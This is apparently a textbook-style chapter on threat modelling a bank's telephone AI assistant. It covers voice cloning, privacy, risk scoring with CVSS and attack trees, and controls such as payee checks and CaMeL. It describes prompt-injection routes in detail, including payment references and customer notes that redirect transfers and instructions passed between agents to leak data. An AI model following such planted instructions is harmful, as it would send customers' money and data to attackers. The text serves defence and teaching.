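A voice assistant can record people who never meant to talk to it. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes Apple's Siri activating when people said "Are you serious?" or "a series of". The bank's line has no wake word, but it can also record speech that wasn't meant for it. If a customer on hold tells her husband how much they owe while the line is still recording, the bank now has their private conversation.

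The husband is in a worse position than the customer because the notice that the bank records calls plays in her ear, and he may never hear it. Speaker verification software could also turn his speech into an embedding if he talks long enough. The team should ask when recording starts and stops, and what the bank does with speech from people who aren't its customers.

A recording helps the bank settle a disputed transfer, but a thief could also use it to clone the customer's voice. According to Hong and colleagues, one free cloning program needs only 30 seconds to two minutes of speech, so a single call may be enough. Telephone sound might produce a poorer clone than a studio recording, but the clone only has to sound right over another telephone. The bank's archive could therefore help thieves get past its own identity check, so each recording should have a deletion date that fits the period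 for disputes.

Speech also reveals things the customer did not choose to tell the bank. King lists age, accent and ethnic origin among the traits that voice disguising software can be designed to hide. A cough or slurred speech may suggest an illness, though a bad line or a visit to the dentist can have a similar effect. If the lending department later used old recordings to estimate customers' age or health, its correct guesses would reveal private information, and it could refuse someone a loan because of a wrong one.

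A transcript leaves out most of this information, so the bank could keep transcripts for longer than recordings. Permission to record a call for disputes should not automatically let other departments analyse the voice.

### Why a customer cannot replace her voiceprint

A customer whose password is stolen can choose another, which makes the old one useless. A voiceprint is harder to replace because it comes from her body and habits. Kassis and Hengartner list the size and shape of the vocal tract and larynx, along with accent, rhythm and pronunciation. She could enrol again, but the new voiceprint would closely resemble the old one. If her voiceprint changed much between recordings, the software would not recognise her on her next call.

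If a customer's voice embedding (the list of numbers that represents their voice) is stolen, the bank can switch to a different verification model and enrol its customers again. The old embedding will then no longer match anything in the new system. But this does not help against a stolen recording, because a clone made from it will still match the customer's voice in the new system. Customers also can't use a different voice at each bank, as they can with passwords, so one good clone may work against several accounts.

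A customer's voice was never much of a secret, since everyone she talks to hears it. The bank should treat a voice match as one piece of evidence about who is calling, and should be able to turn off voice verification for a single customer without shutting her out of the telephone line.

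## Scoring threats and comparing defences on paper

The bank's team now has a long list of threats, from planted customer notes to cloned voices. If it works through them in the order people thought of them, it may spend a month on inaudible commands while the transfer tool can still debit any account. Moia and colleagues point out that nobody has the resources to eliminate every threat, and that some attacks would cost more than the attacker could earn from them. The team therefore has to rank the threats, and estimate roughly how much each defence would help before paying for it.

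A team can score threats on paper in three common ways. A grid combines a rating for likelihood with a rating for impact. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) calculates a score from a fixed set of choices. An attack tree joins several steps into a path, so the team can score the whole path.

### A likelihood-by-impact grid

In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment*, their earlier study of the healthcare assistant, Nagaraja and Bahsi score threats on a grid of likelihood and impact. Likelihood runs from 1 (rare, needing insider access or unusual conditions) to 5 (almost certain, because the attack is trivial or people have already seen it in practice). Impact runs from 1 (no clinical harm) to 5 (life-threatening harm or failure of the whole system). They base the likelihood of each harm on the easiest route to it, judged by how much the attacker must know about the organisation and how much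 technical skill the attack takes.

| Harm | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedure | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's details affect another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The bank can use the same method if it rewrites the impact scale in terms of customers and money. Suppose the team rates a planted note that redirects a transfer as 3 × 4 = 12. A wrong answer about a fee happens every day but costs little, so that scores 5 × 2 = 10. A caller getting the transfer tool to debit strangers' accounts is less likely but could ruin the bank, so that scores 2 × 5 = 10.

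The last two threats now have the same score, but they clearly shouldn't have the same priority. The ratings only rank threats, so an impact of 5 does not mean two and a half times as bad as an impact of 2. Emptying customers' accounts may be thousands of times worse than misquoting a fee. The team should keep both ratings visible and discuss every threat with an impact of 5, whatever its score.

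Grids that sort threats into bands can also rank one threat above another whose likelihood and impact have a larger product. Moia and colleagues scored threats with the OWASP Risk Rating, which averages eight ratings for likelihood and four for technical impact, each from 0 to 9, and uses the two averages to assign a label. One threat averaged 5.75 for both and was labelled medium. Another averaged 6.5 for likelihood and 3.75 for impact. Its product was smaller (24.4 compared with 33.1), but it was labelled high because its likelihood was above 6, the line between medium and high.

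### How CVSS works

CVSS leaves less room for opinion because the scorer must choose from fixed options. Security teams use it to rate software flaws out of 10. Version 4.0 came out in 2023, but many published scores, including those in the studies below, still use version 3.1.

One part of the score, exploitability, represents how easy the attack is:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

| Factor | What the scorer decides | Options |
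|---|---|---|
| AV, attack vector | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85, same local network 0.62, access to the machine's system 0.55, physical contact 0.20 |
| AC, attack complexity | Whether the attack needs special conditions, such as exact timing | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| PR, privileges required | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, ordinary user 0.62, administrator 0.27 |
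| UI, user interaction | Whether someone other than the attacker must do something | No 0.85, yes 0.62 |

An impostor can phone the bank from anywhere, at any time, without an account or anyone's help. If the team treats the telephone line as a network, the attack's exploitability score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, the highest the formula can produce.

The other part is impact. The scorer rates the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) as none (0), low (0.22) or high (0.56):

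Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

The base score is the sum of impact and exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. These equations apply when the harm stays within the system that has the flaw, and CVSS uses different ones when it spreads further. If the impostor changes where money goes and causes no other harm, the integrity impact is rated high and the impact score is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Adding the exploitability score of 3.89 gives 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5.

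The stranger who sends a penny with a false account number in the reference gets a lower score. The model reads his text only after the customer calls, so CVSS counts the attack as requiring user interaction, which lowers exploitability to 2.84 and the base score to 6.5. An attacker who has to trick someone into opening a file gets the same reduction, but the stranger doesn't have to persuade anyone to do anything unusual, because 10,000 people already ring the bank every day. Ranking this indirect attack below a direct one is also doubtful, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed far more often against indirect attacks than against direct ones.

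### How well CVSS separates attacks on language models

Moia and colleagues gave several kinds of jailbreak the same CVSS score, 7.6, because the same options applied to all of them. The scores did reflect where the model ran. Impersonating a user scored 6.4 when the application ran in the cloud and 5.0 when the model ran on the user's own device, where the attack is harder to carry out from a distance. The bank therefore can't copy a score from a paper without checking that the paper's system resembles its own. The scores could not reflect that a rented cloud exposes the model to the cloud company's staff as well as the developer's.

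*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) tests CVSS and three other scoring systems on 56 attacks against language models, eight from each of seven types. Three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) rated each attack, and the researchers checked the AI systems' reasoning and used the average rating as the score. The scores varied little from one attack to the next. The researchers conclude that fixed options like those in CVSS suit these attacks poorly. Scoring systems with more general factors separated the attacks better.

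Eight jailbreaks that require access to the model's internals had CVSS scores between 6.9 and 8.5. Four of them had identical ratings for every factor. Three of those four received 7.5, the score the standard formula gives, but the fourth received 7.1.

Part of the similarity could come from the method, because averaging three ratings pulls unusual ones towards the middle. Also, when GPT-4o gave two attacks identical scores under the OWASP Risk Rating, the researchers asked it for distinct evaluations, and it changed some of its scores. The resulting differences may come more from the request than from the attacks themselves.

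To validate the method, Mansour Bahar and Wazan had the AI systems score nine known software flaws, and the CVSS choices matched the official ones for seven. This is weak support because the official scores were public and may have been in the systems' training data. But Moia and colleagues assigned their ratings themselves and also got many ties, so the finding that many threats get the same score is probably right.

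OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for this reason. It combines a CVSS score with ratings for features that make an AI agent riskier, such as autonomy, tools and memory. This should help a firm compare the bank's assistant with a chatbot that can only talk. It may help less with ranking the threats to the bank's assistant, because a planted note and an impostor both reach the same assistant, with the same tools and memory.

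### Joining steps into a path

Many attacks take several steps, and the score of one step can mislead if another is much harder. An attack-defence tree is an attack tree with each defence attached to the step it hinders. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi draw one for each of three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records and making the records unavailable. They give each step a CVSS exploitability score and combine the scores by these rules:

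- If the attacker can choose between steps, take the highest score, because he will choose the easiest.
- If he must complete several steps, take the lowest score, because the hardest one limits him.
- If the steps must happen in a certain order, take the lowest score as well.

The calculation counts impact only once, at the goal. A stolen login can lead to a wrong treatment or a leaked record, and the harm differs even though stealing the login is equally difficult in both cases. Scoring impact at every step would also count the same harm several times along a path.

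To score a single step, the researchers look for a similar published software flaw with an official CVSS rating and use the options selected in that rating. If several flaws fit, they take the one that is easiest to exploit, and if none fits, they adapt the rating of a related flaw.

On the prompt-injection path, the attacker first needs a way to get text to the model. The tree has five:

| Way in | Exploitability |
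|---|---|
| Take over a user's machine | 3.89 |
| Take over a user's account | 2.84 |
| Be a legitimate user with bad intentions | 2.84 |
| Intercept the web session | 2.22 |
| Steal an access key | 2.07 |

The attacker can choose among them, so this stage scores 3.89. He then has to inject his instructions, directly or through outside material. Both options score 3.89, so the second stage does too. The path's score is the lower of the two, also 3.89. Interfering with treatment is a loss of integrity, so the impact is 3.60 and the base score is 7.5, the same as for the bank's impostor.

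The injection step has low complexity if most of the ways in do, and high complexity otherwise. Here four of the five ways in have low complexity, so the injection step does too.

### What the defences do to the score

A defence changes one or more of the options. For example, Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that a second login factor raises the privileges an attacker needs to take over an account from "ordinary user" to "administrator", which lowers that step from 2.84 to 1.23. Each defence also has a cost level, from 1 for a small configuration change to 4 for something like a permanent staff of human reviewers. These are the results for the prompt-injection path:

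| Defences | Getting in | Injecting | Whole path | Base score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | None |
| Protect users' machines only | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Guard only the injection step | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all five ways in and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

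Protecting the machines helps only a little, because the attacker can take over an account or misuse his own. Hardening all five entry routes lowers the score most. It also makes most of them complex, which lowers the injection step's score to 2.22 even though that step has no guard. Guarding only the injection step achieves less, but it may be the practical choice for a team that can't change the rest of the platform.

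Adding human approval for high-impact actions does not change the path's score, which is the lower of the scores for getting in and for injection. Approval lowers the injection score from 2.22 to 1.62, but getting in already scores 1.62. Approval would improve the path's score only if it brought the injection score below 1.62.

Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this plateau an advantage because it can help a team avoid paying twice for the same reduction. They still recommend human approval as a last safeguard. This recommendation is easier to defend than the score, because an attacker who has broken in must also get past a person. Schneier's attack trees would reflect this, since they add up the costs of steps that an attacker must complete together. If breaking in costs the attacker £5,000 and approval raises the cost of a successful injection from £1,000 to £4,000, the cost of the whole attack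 rises from £6,000 to £9,000.

The best place for a defence also depends on the attack path. For attacks on the program that plans and runs the assistant's tasks, controls on the running tasks alone lowered exploitability to 1.62, as much as hardening every entry point did.

### Problems with the path scores

Before any defences are applied, 13 of the study's 15 paths score 7.5, so a hospital could hardly use these scores to decide which to deal with first. Nagaraja and Bahsi cite Mansour Bahar and Wazan's finding and argue that CVSS can separate threats better once the steps form paths, but their own baseline scores don't support this.

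The scoring rules make this clustering likely, because a stage reaches the maximum of 3.89 if any of its alternatives is easy, and a path reaches it if every stage has an easy alternative. Each goal also has only one type of harm, rated "high", so the impact score is always 3.60, whether the harm is a fatal misdiagnosis or a leaked record.

Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that the clustering follows from two deliberate choices: they selected serious attacks that work over a network, and they scored the system before it had any defences. They advise readers to look at how much a defence changes a score and which steps it affects, and warn that two paths with equal scores may need quite different defences. The advice is reasonable, but it makes the results depend on how well they estimate the effects of defences.

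Those effects are assumptions, since nobody attacked a real system with and without each defence. A guard that raises attack complexity from low to high lowers the injection step's score from 3.89 to 2.22, whether it stops 10% of attacks or 99%. The guard model that Feng and colleagues tested on spoken jailbreaks stopped nearly all attacks of one kind and hardly any of another, but this method would have lowered the score by the same amount for both.

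Nagaraja and Bahsi leave alarms and logs out of the score because these do not make any attack harder to carry out, but treat them as a useful addition. This is a large omission for a bank. In one of the alleged frauds with an imitated chief executive, for example, only a late check by the back office stopped the payment.

The score also depends on which published flaws a threat is compared with. The 3.89 for getting in comes entirely from taking over a user's machine. Attackers could exploit one of the flaws behind that number, in Microsoft's document server SharePoint, without any action by a user. But malware on a clinician's laptop often depends on her opening a file. With user interaction set to "yes", this way in would score 2.84, and the base score for the whole path would be 6.5 before the hospital had spent anything on defences.

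#### Indirect injection and the rule for ties

The tree requires one of the five ways in even for indirect injection, but someone who plants text in a public knowledge base doesn't need a user's account, machine or key. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment* gives a more convincing precondition for indirect injection, that the system uses outside material without cleaning it.

Suppose the bank copies the tree, adds outside material as a sixth way in, with an exploitability of 3.89, and hardens the other five as in the study. None of these defences would stop the stranger with the penny, so the path should stay at 3.89. However, three of the six ways in now have high complexity and three have low. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat a tie as high, so the injection step and the whole path fall to 2.22, and the base score drops from 7.5 to 5.9.

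Nagaraja and Bahsi call this treatment of ties conservative, but it may make the attack look harder than it is. In risk assessment, a conservative assumption usually overstates the danger. The rule doesn't affect the table of defences above, because five ways in can't produce a tie.

They link the two stages because they think an attacker who had to struggle to get in is usually in a worse position for the next step. That may be true of the route the attacker uses, but every route counts towards the majority, and it is hard to see why the unused ones should matter.

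#### Repeated attempts

The exploitability formula does not include the number of attempts, although in the *BrowseSafe++* tests repeated attempts usually succeeded against some models that had blocked nearly every first attempt. A bank that hangs up after three suspicious requests could get the same score as one that lets a caller keep trying.

Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge that CVSS 3.1 has no direct way to represent floods of prompts, agents that repeat the same steps endlessly, or attacks that run up costs, so they approximate these with the four existing factors. They suggest repeating the analysis with version 4.0, which has more detailed options. The newer version might produce fewer ties, but the effects of the defences would still be assumptions.

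### Ranking without formulas

A small team can skip the formulas and still use the most useful ideas behind them. It can start by writing each threat as a sentence with a cause and a loss, such as "A stranger's payment reference sends a customer's savings to the wrong account." These sentences are much easier to compare than labels like "prompt injection".

The team can often estimate the frequency of accidents. If the assistant misquotes a fee in one call in 1,000, or ten calls a day, the bank can work out the cost of ten refunds. For attacks, a description such as "an outsider could do this today with a phone" or "this needs an employee's help" is usually more honest than an invented percentage.

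The team can then sort the threats into three groups: fix before launch, fix later, and accept for now. Any threat that an outsider could carry out today and the bank could not undo belongs in the first group. When two threats seem equal, the team can ask which one it would fix if it had money for only one, and write down the reason so that any mistake in it is easy to find later.

To compare defences, the team can write the worst loss at the top of a whiteboard and draw every route to it. If that loss is a customer's savings being stolen, the routes include a cloned voice, a planted note and a false payment reference. For each possible defence, the team crosses out the routes it would block. A better voice check might block the cloned voice, but not the note or the reference, because in both of those cases the real customer is calling. A rule in the program that allows transfers only to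 payees the customer saved earlier could block all three, as long as the attacker can't add a payee first.

Crossing out routes relies on the team's assumptions, just as the CVSS calculation does. The team should therefore mark any route it crossed out without a test, particularly if the defence depends on the model detecting an attack.

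## Turning findings into controls

Once the bank's team has ranked its threats, it has to decide what to do about each one. It records the decisions in a threat register, the part of the threat model that gives each threat its own row. Completing a row takes six steps:

1. Write the threat as a sentence that names who causes it, by what route and to what effect.
2. Choose whether to remove the threat, reduce it, transfer it or accept it.
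3. Place the control at a particular point on the route.
4. Name an owner.
5. State a test that the control could fail.
6. Record the residual risk and who accepted it.

A finding such as "Instructions in a stranger's payment reference make the assistant send a customer's savings to the stranger's account" gives the team a route to block and a result to test for. A row that reads "Prompt injection: improve the system prompt" is nearly useless, because nobody can tell when the work is finished.

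The bank could remove this threat by stopping the assistant from making transfers, or reduce it by limiting who the assistant can pay. Insurance would shift some of the cost to an insurer, but it wouldn't help a customer whose rent is due tomorrow. The bank might accept the risk of inaudible commands for now, since an attacker needs a loudspeaker near the right customer during her call.

A control's position affects which threats it covers. A hostile letter passes through a clerk, the customer notes, the context window, the model's tool request and the assistant program before it affects the ledger. Training clerks to spot suspicious letters would help only with letters. Checking the payee just before the money is sent also covers hostile text in payment references and the model's own mistakes. That check doesn't cover what the assistant says aloud, so the team may still need a control earlier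 on the route.

The owner should be someone who can change the control, such as the head of payments engineering. If the owner is "the AI team", each member can assume someone else is looking after it.

### Controls that hold whatever the model does

Some controls keep working even when an attacker has completely fooled the model, while others work only if the model, or a second model that checks it, works as intended. The bank can often use either kind for the same purpose.

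| Purpose | Holds whatever the model does | Works only some of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Protect other people's accounts | The transfer tool can debit only the caller's accounts | The system prompt forbids debiting anyone else |
| Limit costs | The program stops after ten model calls | The system prompt asks the model to be economical |
| Keep hostile notes away from transfers | The program loads no notes on calls that can move money | A filter removes suspicious notes, or training teaches the model to ignore them |
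| Confirm a transfer | The program waits for approval in the bank's app | The model asks, "Shall I send it?" |

Brauchler's exercise of replacing the model with an attacker is a quick way to tell which column a control belongs in. *Bounded Agents* (2026) used a similar idea in an experiment that inserted malicious tool calls directly, so the result depended mainly on the limits outside the model and hardly on whether the model would have fallen for an attack.

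Controls outside the model can still fail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that they work only if every action passes through them and the designers have classified the trusted inputs correctly. They can also allow too much. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an isolated system that is allowed to send email. An injected instruction can still make it send out private data in a plausible message.

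Controls that depend on a model tend to perform better in their developers' tests than against a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each one. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, they bypassed most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the developers had originally reported near-zero attack success rates for many of them.

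Controls outside the model should guard actions that the bank can't undo. If a filter stops 99% of hostile payment references, an attacker can keep sending them in one-penny payments until one gets through, and the bank might never recover the money. A filter that stops 99% of false fee quotes could be useful, because the bank can refund the customers who are still misled, and it will have 99% fewer refunds to make.

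#### Binding an approval to one request

A confirmation is only reliable if the action the program carries out is the one that somebody approved. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, describe a way to ensure this. For a bank transfer, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The model proposes a transfer.
2. Separate software adds the caller's identity and the session, and writes every detail of the request in a fixed format.
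3. A set of rules, and the customer if necessary, approves that exact request.
4. The only component that can move money checks that the request still matches the approval, that the approval is recent and that nobody has used it before.

If one digit of the payee's account number changes after the approval, the last component rejects the transfer. It can then return a fixed message suggesting a safe alternative, so the caller isn't simply cut off.

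In Ma and Schmid's tests on AgentDojo, the whole system lowered the attack success rate from 31.48% to 0.64%, but it also lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 70.10% to 60.82%. The tests used GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, so task completion might fall less with a newer one. The design also can't check whether a permitted action is what the customer meant, so a payment to the wrong sister will go through if the customer approves it.

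### Limiting what one agent combines

The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* explains that an attacker can steal data from such an agent by planting instructions in something it reads.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

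- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as with a person's approval. The third property is broader than Willison's because it covers changes as well as messages. This suits the bank, whose main worry about a false payee is that money will leave, even if no data is leaked.

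The bank's assistant has all three properties, since it reads payment references, sees balances and makes transfers. The bank could split the work between two sessions, one that answers questions using the notes and payment history but has no transfer tool, and another that makes transfers without loading any free text. Meta also allows an agent to change its combination of properties partway through a session, as long as this doesn't complete the route from untrusted input to harm.

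Removing the notes doesn't help if the caller is an impostor, so the transfer session still needs approval from outside the conversation. The rule also doesn't cover hallucinations or other mistakes, as Meta acknowledges, so an agent with only two of the properties can still tell a customer the wrong fee.

### Separating the planner from the reader

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, which is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes six designs that move towards this standard by making the agent less flexible.

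In the simplest design, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. This would suit blocking a card. The model matches "I've lost my purse" to the card-blocking function, the program runs it, and no text from the ledger can influence what happens next.

Another design fixes the list of tool calls before the agent reads anything untrusted. Hostile text then can't add a call, but it can still change the details of one already on the list. A third design removes the user's words from the context window once the model has turned them into a request, so they can't also influence the reply.

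Willison proposed a more flexible arrangement in 2023, with two models, a planner and a reader. The planner receives the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. The reader processes untrusted text but can't use tools. Ordinary software stores the reader's output under a label such as "account number", and the planner can refer to the label without receiving the text it stands for.

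This prevents a payment reference from making the planner send an email or change an address, but it doesn't necessarily protect the customer's money. If the planner uses the reader to find her sister's account number, a false reference can make the reader return the thief's number. The planner will then request the transfer to the thief's account.

### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, adds a record of where each piece of data came from. When the bank's customer asks to send £200 to her sister, CaMeL would work like this:

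1. The planner reads her request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program: fetch the recent payments, have the reader find the sister's account number, and transfer £200 to it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the payments.
3. The reader finds "sister's new account" in the stranger's reference and returns his number.
4. The interpreter labels the number as coming from the payment history, where strangers can write.
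5. Before the transfer, it checks a rule that the payee must not come from untrusted text, and refuses.

The labels also record who may read each value, so the interpreter can keep spouses' notes apart as well.

The last step depends on the bank having written the rule. Without it, CaMeL still protects the plan but sends the money to the stranger. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) both tested CaMeL without such rules. Their results are therefore about attacks that add actions to the plan, while the bank's most likely loss comes from a false detail in an action the customer requested.

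Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, extend CaMeL to check the whole plan before any tool runs. One of their rules fits the bank almost exactly:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every possible path through the plan". The rule requires that whenever the plan sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted text. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path, and the planner can try to write a safer plan. On a call, this would spare the customer lookups that end in a refusal. However, the checker simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

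The bank may not need all of this. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a simpler system, ROPE, which tracks only the sensitive details of a tool call and blocks the call if any of them came from untrusted content rather than from the user. With only three tools, the bank could fairly easily write a similar check for the payee and the amount.

### What these designs cost and what still gets through

The table shows how much these designs reduce an agent's ability to finish ordinary work. The tests used different models and tasks, so the results are not a ranking of the designs.

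| Design | Test | Effect on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Industrial maintenance tasks, five models | 21.6 percentage points lower on average, 13.4 for the two strongest models |
| CaMeL adapted to agents that operate a screen | 109 tasks that the unprotected agent had completed | 28% completed on one attempt, 57% completed at least once in five |
| SecureClaw | AgentDojo | 9.3 points lower |
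| *Bounded Agents* | AgentDojo | 8.6 points lower in interactive use |

Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of CaMeL's failures to the planner fixing its plan before it has any data. An ordinary agent can look up a payment, find that it needs another document and fetch it. CaMeL can do so only if its plan already allowed for that. The 57% figure for screen-operating agents is generous because it assumes that somebody can pick out the successful attempt from five and discard the rest, which isn't possible with an action such as a bank transfer.

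An unfinished task can also make a defence look safer than it is. *MetaPermit* (2026) counted 5,581 attack cases in which CaMeL stayed secure but did not finish the user's task. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls. An assistant that stops after looking up a balance is hard to trick into making a transfer, but it also can't complete a transfer the caller wants. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters and prompts, which is a serious drawback on the telephone.

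The bank might lose less than these figures suggest, because its callers ask for a few predictable things. The developers could write the plan for a transfer themselves, and the model would only fill in the payee and the amount.

Security results for CaMeL are mostly favourable. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested CaMeL and two other systems that restrict tool calls, DRIFT and Progent, against attacks that tamper with the user's task. On average over five models, at least one attack succeeded in about 6 of 90 cases under CaMeL, 34 under DRIFT and 43 under Progent. According to *AutoDojo*, DRIFT and Progent both use a language model to set or update their restrictions. This may explain part of the difference.

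*INFUSE* reports contrary evidence. It adapted CaMeL and Progent to its own test and compared each with no defence on five models. In nine of the ten comparisons, it could not distinguish the attack success rate with the defence from the rate without it. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, but any bank that builds "something like CaMeL" will also be using its own adaptation.

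#### A successor for several agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL can fail when one agent passes work to another, even when every agent runs it. In their example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. A hostile instruction in the applicant database gets into the summary. The first agent treats the summary as untrusted data, but includes it in a message to a second agent. The second agent treats the whole message as its user's instructions and emails the applicants' data to the attacker.

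Multi-CaMeL, the successor to CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The second planner sees only the instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text derived from a tool's output. In tests on five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL's completion rate on the industrial tasks was a further 3.2 percentage points below CaMeL's, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models. The benchmark's attacks may be too easy to resist, though, since none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence.

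Multi-CaMeL still lets untrusted data determine which of the planner's prewritten branches runs. Suppose the bank's plan is "if the notes show that bank staff approved this payee, make the transfer; otherwise, ask for approval in the app." A hostile note can't add a step, but it can cause the transfer to happen without approval in the app. The bank should therefore never let free text determine whether a check takes place.

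### Controls for the voice line

A filter on the transcript can't detect a cloned voice or a reply from the television, so the bank needs checks on the audio too. It can run spoofing detection while the caller is speaking and compare the voice during the transfer request with the voice that passed the identity check. If the transcription software reports low confidence in an amount, the program can ask the caller to key it in.

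Because most spoofing alarms are false, the bank should respond to one as it would to a call from an unfamiliar number or an app installed on a new phone the day before. In each case, the caller should have to approve even a small transfer in the app. This takes a genuine customer a few seconds and stops a thief who has only a cloned voice.

The second factor must not be something else the caller says. A relative can easily know the customer's date of birth, and fraudsters often persuade customers to read out one-time codes. An app that shows "Pay £500 to J. Smith, account ending 4471" is better because the customer can see what she is approving. Customers without a smartphone need an alternative, such as a small device that displays the payment and produces an approval code for it.

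Reading the transfer back to the caller helps with mishearing. The program should build the sentence from the request it is about to run, because the model might describe a different transfer from the one it requested. The sentence should give the payee's registered name and the amount in both words and digits, such as "Fifteen pounds, one five, to Anna Jones." This makes it easier for the caller to notice if the software heard "fifty" instead of "fifteen". The caller could then key in two digits chosen at random for that transfer, so that an echo or a voice from the television can't confirm it. An impostor can press keys too, so this doesn't replace the app.

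The limits on how long the bank keeps recordings should also cover voiceprints. The bank should delete a customer's voiceprint when she stops using voice verification.

### Three findings carried through

#### A hostile customer note

The fraudster's letter puts a false account number in the customer's notes, and the assistant uses that number when she asks to move money to her savings. The bank would have difficulty filtering out such notes because a convincing one looks like ordinary business. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) tested a filter for agent memory that blocked 8 of 10 legitimate regulatory documents and still missed half of the attacker's entries.

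The main control is therefore a rule in the program that the assistant can pay only the customer's own accounts and payees she has saved, and that she can add a payee only in the app. The program takes the account number from this list of accounts and payees, never from the context window.

The notes can still mislead the assistant in other ways, so each one should also carry a permanent label that shows who wrote it. *The Misattribution Gap* shows why the label has to be permanent. FIDES, the labelling system from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, blocked 99 of 101 attacks within a session. But it kept its labels only until the session ended, and of the 110 attacks that continued into a later session, 101 lost their labels and succeeded. A version that saved the label with the record blocked at least 90%. Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet* also recommends expiry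 dates and size limits for an agent's memory, which would eventually remove an unnoticed hostile note.

#### A cloned voice asking for a transfer

A thief who passes the voice check can ask for any transfer the customer could make. The saved-payee rule stops him from sending money to a new account. Once a customer's telephone transfers to other people exceed £250 in a day, the bank also requires her to approve each further one in the app.

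The limit still lets most customers pay a sister or a plumber by voice alone. But someone who is already a saved payee, such as a controlling husband with a recording of his wife's voice, could use it to pay himself. The bank could let any customer set her own limit to zero without giving a reason.

#### A costly request loop

In the invented example of the customer who wants three years of spending by shop, the model needs 37 calls and the request costs £2.89. The best response is to remove the loop by adding a function that calculates the totals in the bank's database and returns one short table. If the table is no longer than a month's list of payments, the request needs two model calls and costs 1.6p.

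Other loops will turn up, so the program should also stop any request after ten model calls. At the same invented prices, each request's input then costs at most 24p. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) includes related patterns for agent software, namely rate limits on incoming requests and a circuit breaker that stops sending work to a failing model supplier. When the program reaches a limit, the assistant can offer to send the customer a statement.

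#### The finished register

The table gives the finished entries, one threat to a column so that the text fits.

| | Hostile note | Cloned voice | Costly loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | A fraudster's letter puts a false account number in a customer's notes, and her next transfer goes to him | A thief uses a clone of a customer's voice to pass the identity check and move her money | A caller's request starts dozens of model calls, which raises the bill and slows other calls |
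| Response | Reduce | Reduce | Remove the known loop, reduce the rest |
| Control and place | The program checks the payee against the saved list before the transfer; every note keeps its author's label | The same payee check; approval in the app above £250 a day, or for any amount after a spoofing alarm | The database calculates totals; the program stops after ten model calls or when the caller hangs up |
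| Owner | Head of payments engineering | Head of fraud prevention | Head of the assistant team |
| Test | Plant a false number in a test customer's notes and ask for a transfer to savings. Fails if any money reaches that number | Call with a consenting colleague's cloned voice and make the verifier accept it. Fails if money reaches a new payee, or passes the limit without approval | Ask for six years of spending by shop. Fails if the program makes an eleventh model call |
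| Residual risk | The fraudster persuades the customer to add him as a payee; notes can still cause false answers | A saved payee takes up to £250 a day; a thief also has her unlocked phone | An attacker makes many calls from different numbers |
| Accepted by | Director of payments | Director of fraud | Director of telephone banking |

The test for the cloned voice assumes that the verifier has already failed. If the verifier rejected a poor clone, the team would learn nothing about the payee check or the app.

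### Shared controls and new threats

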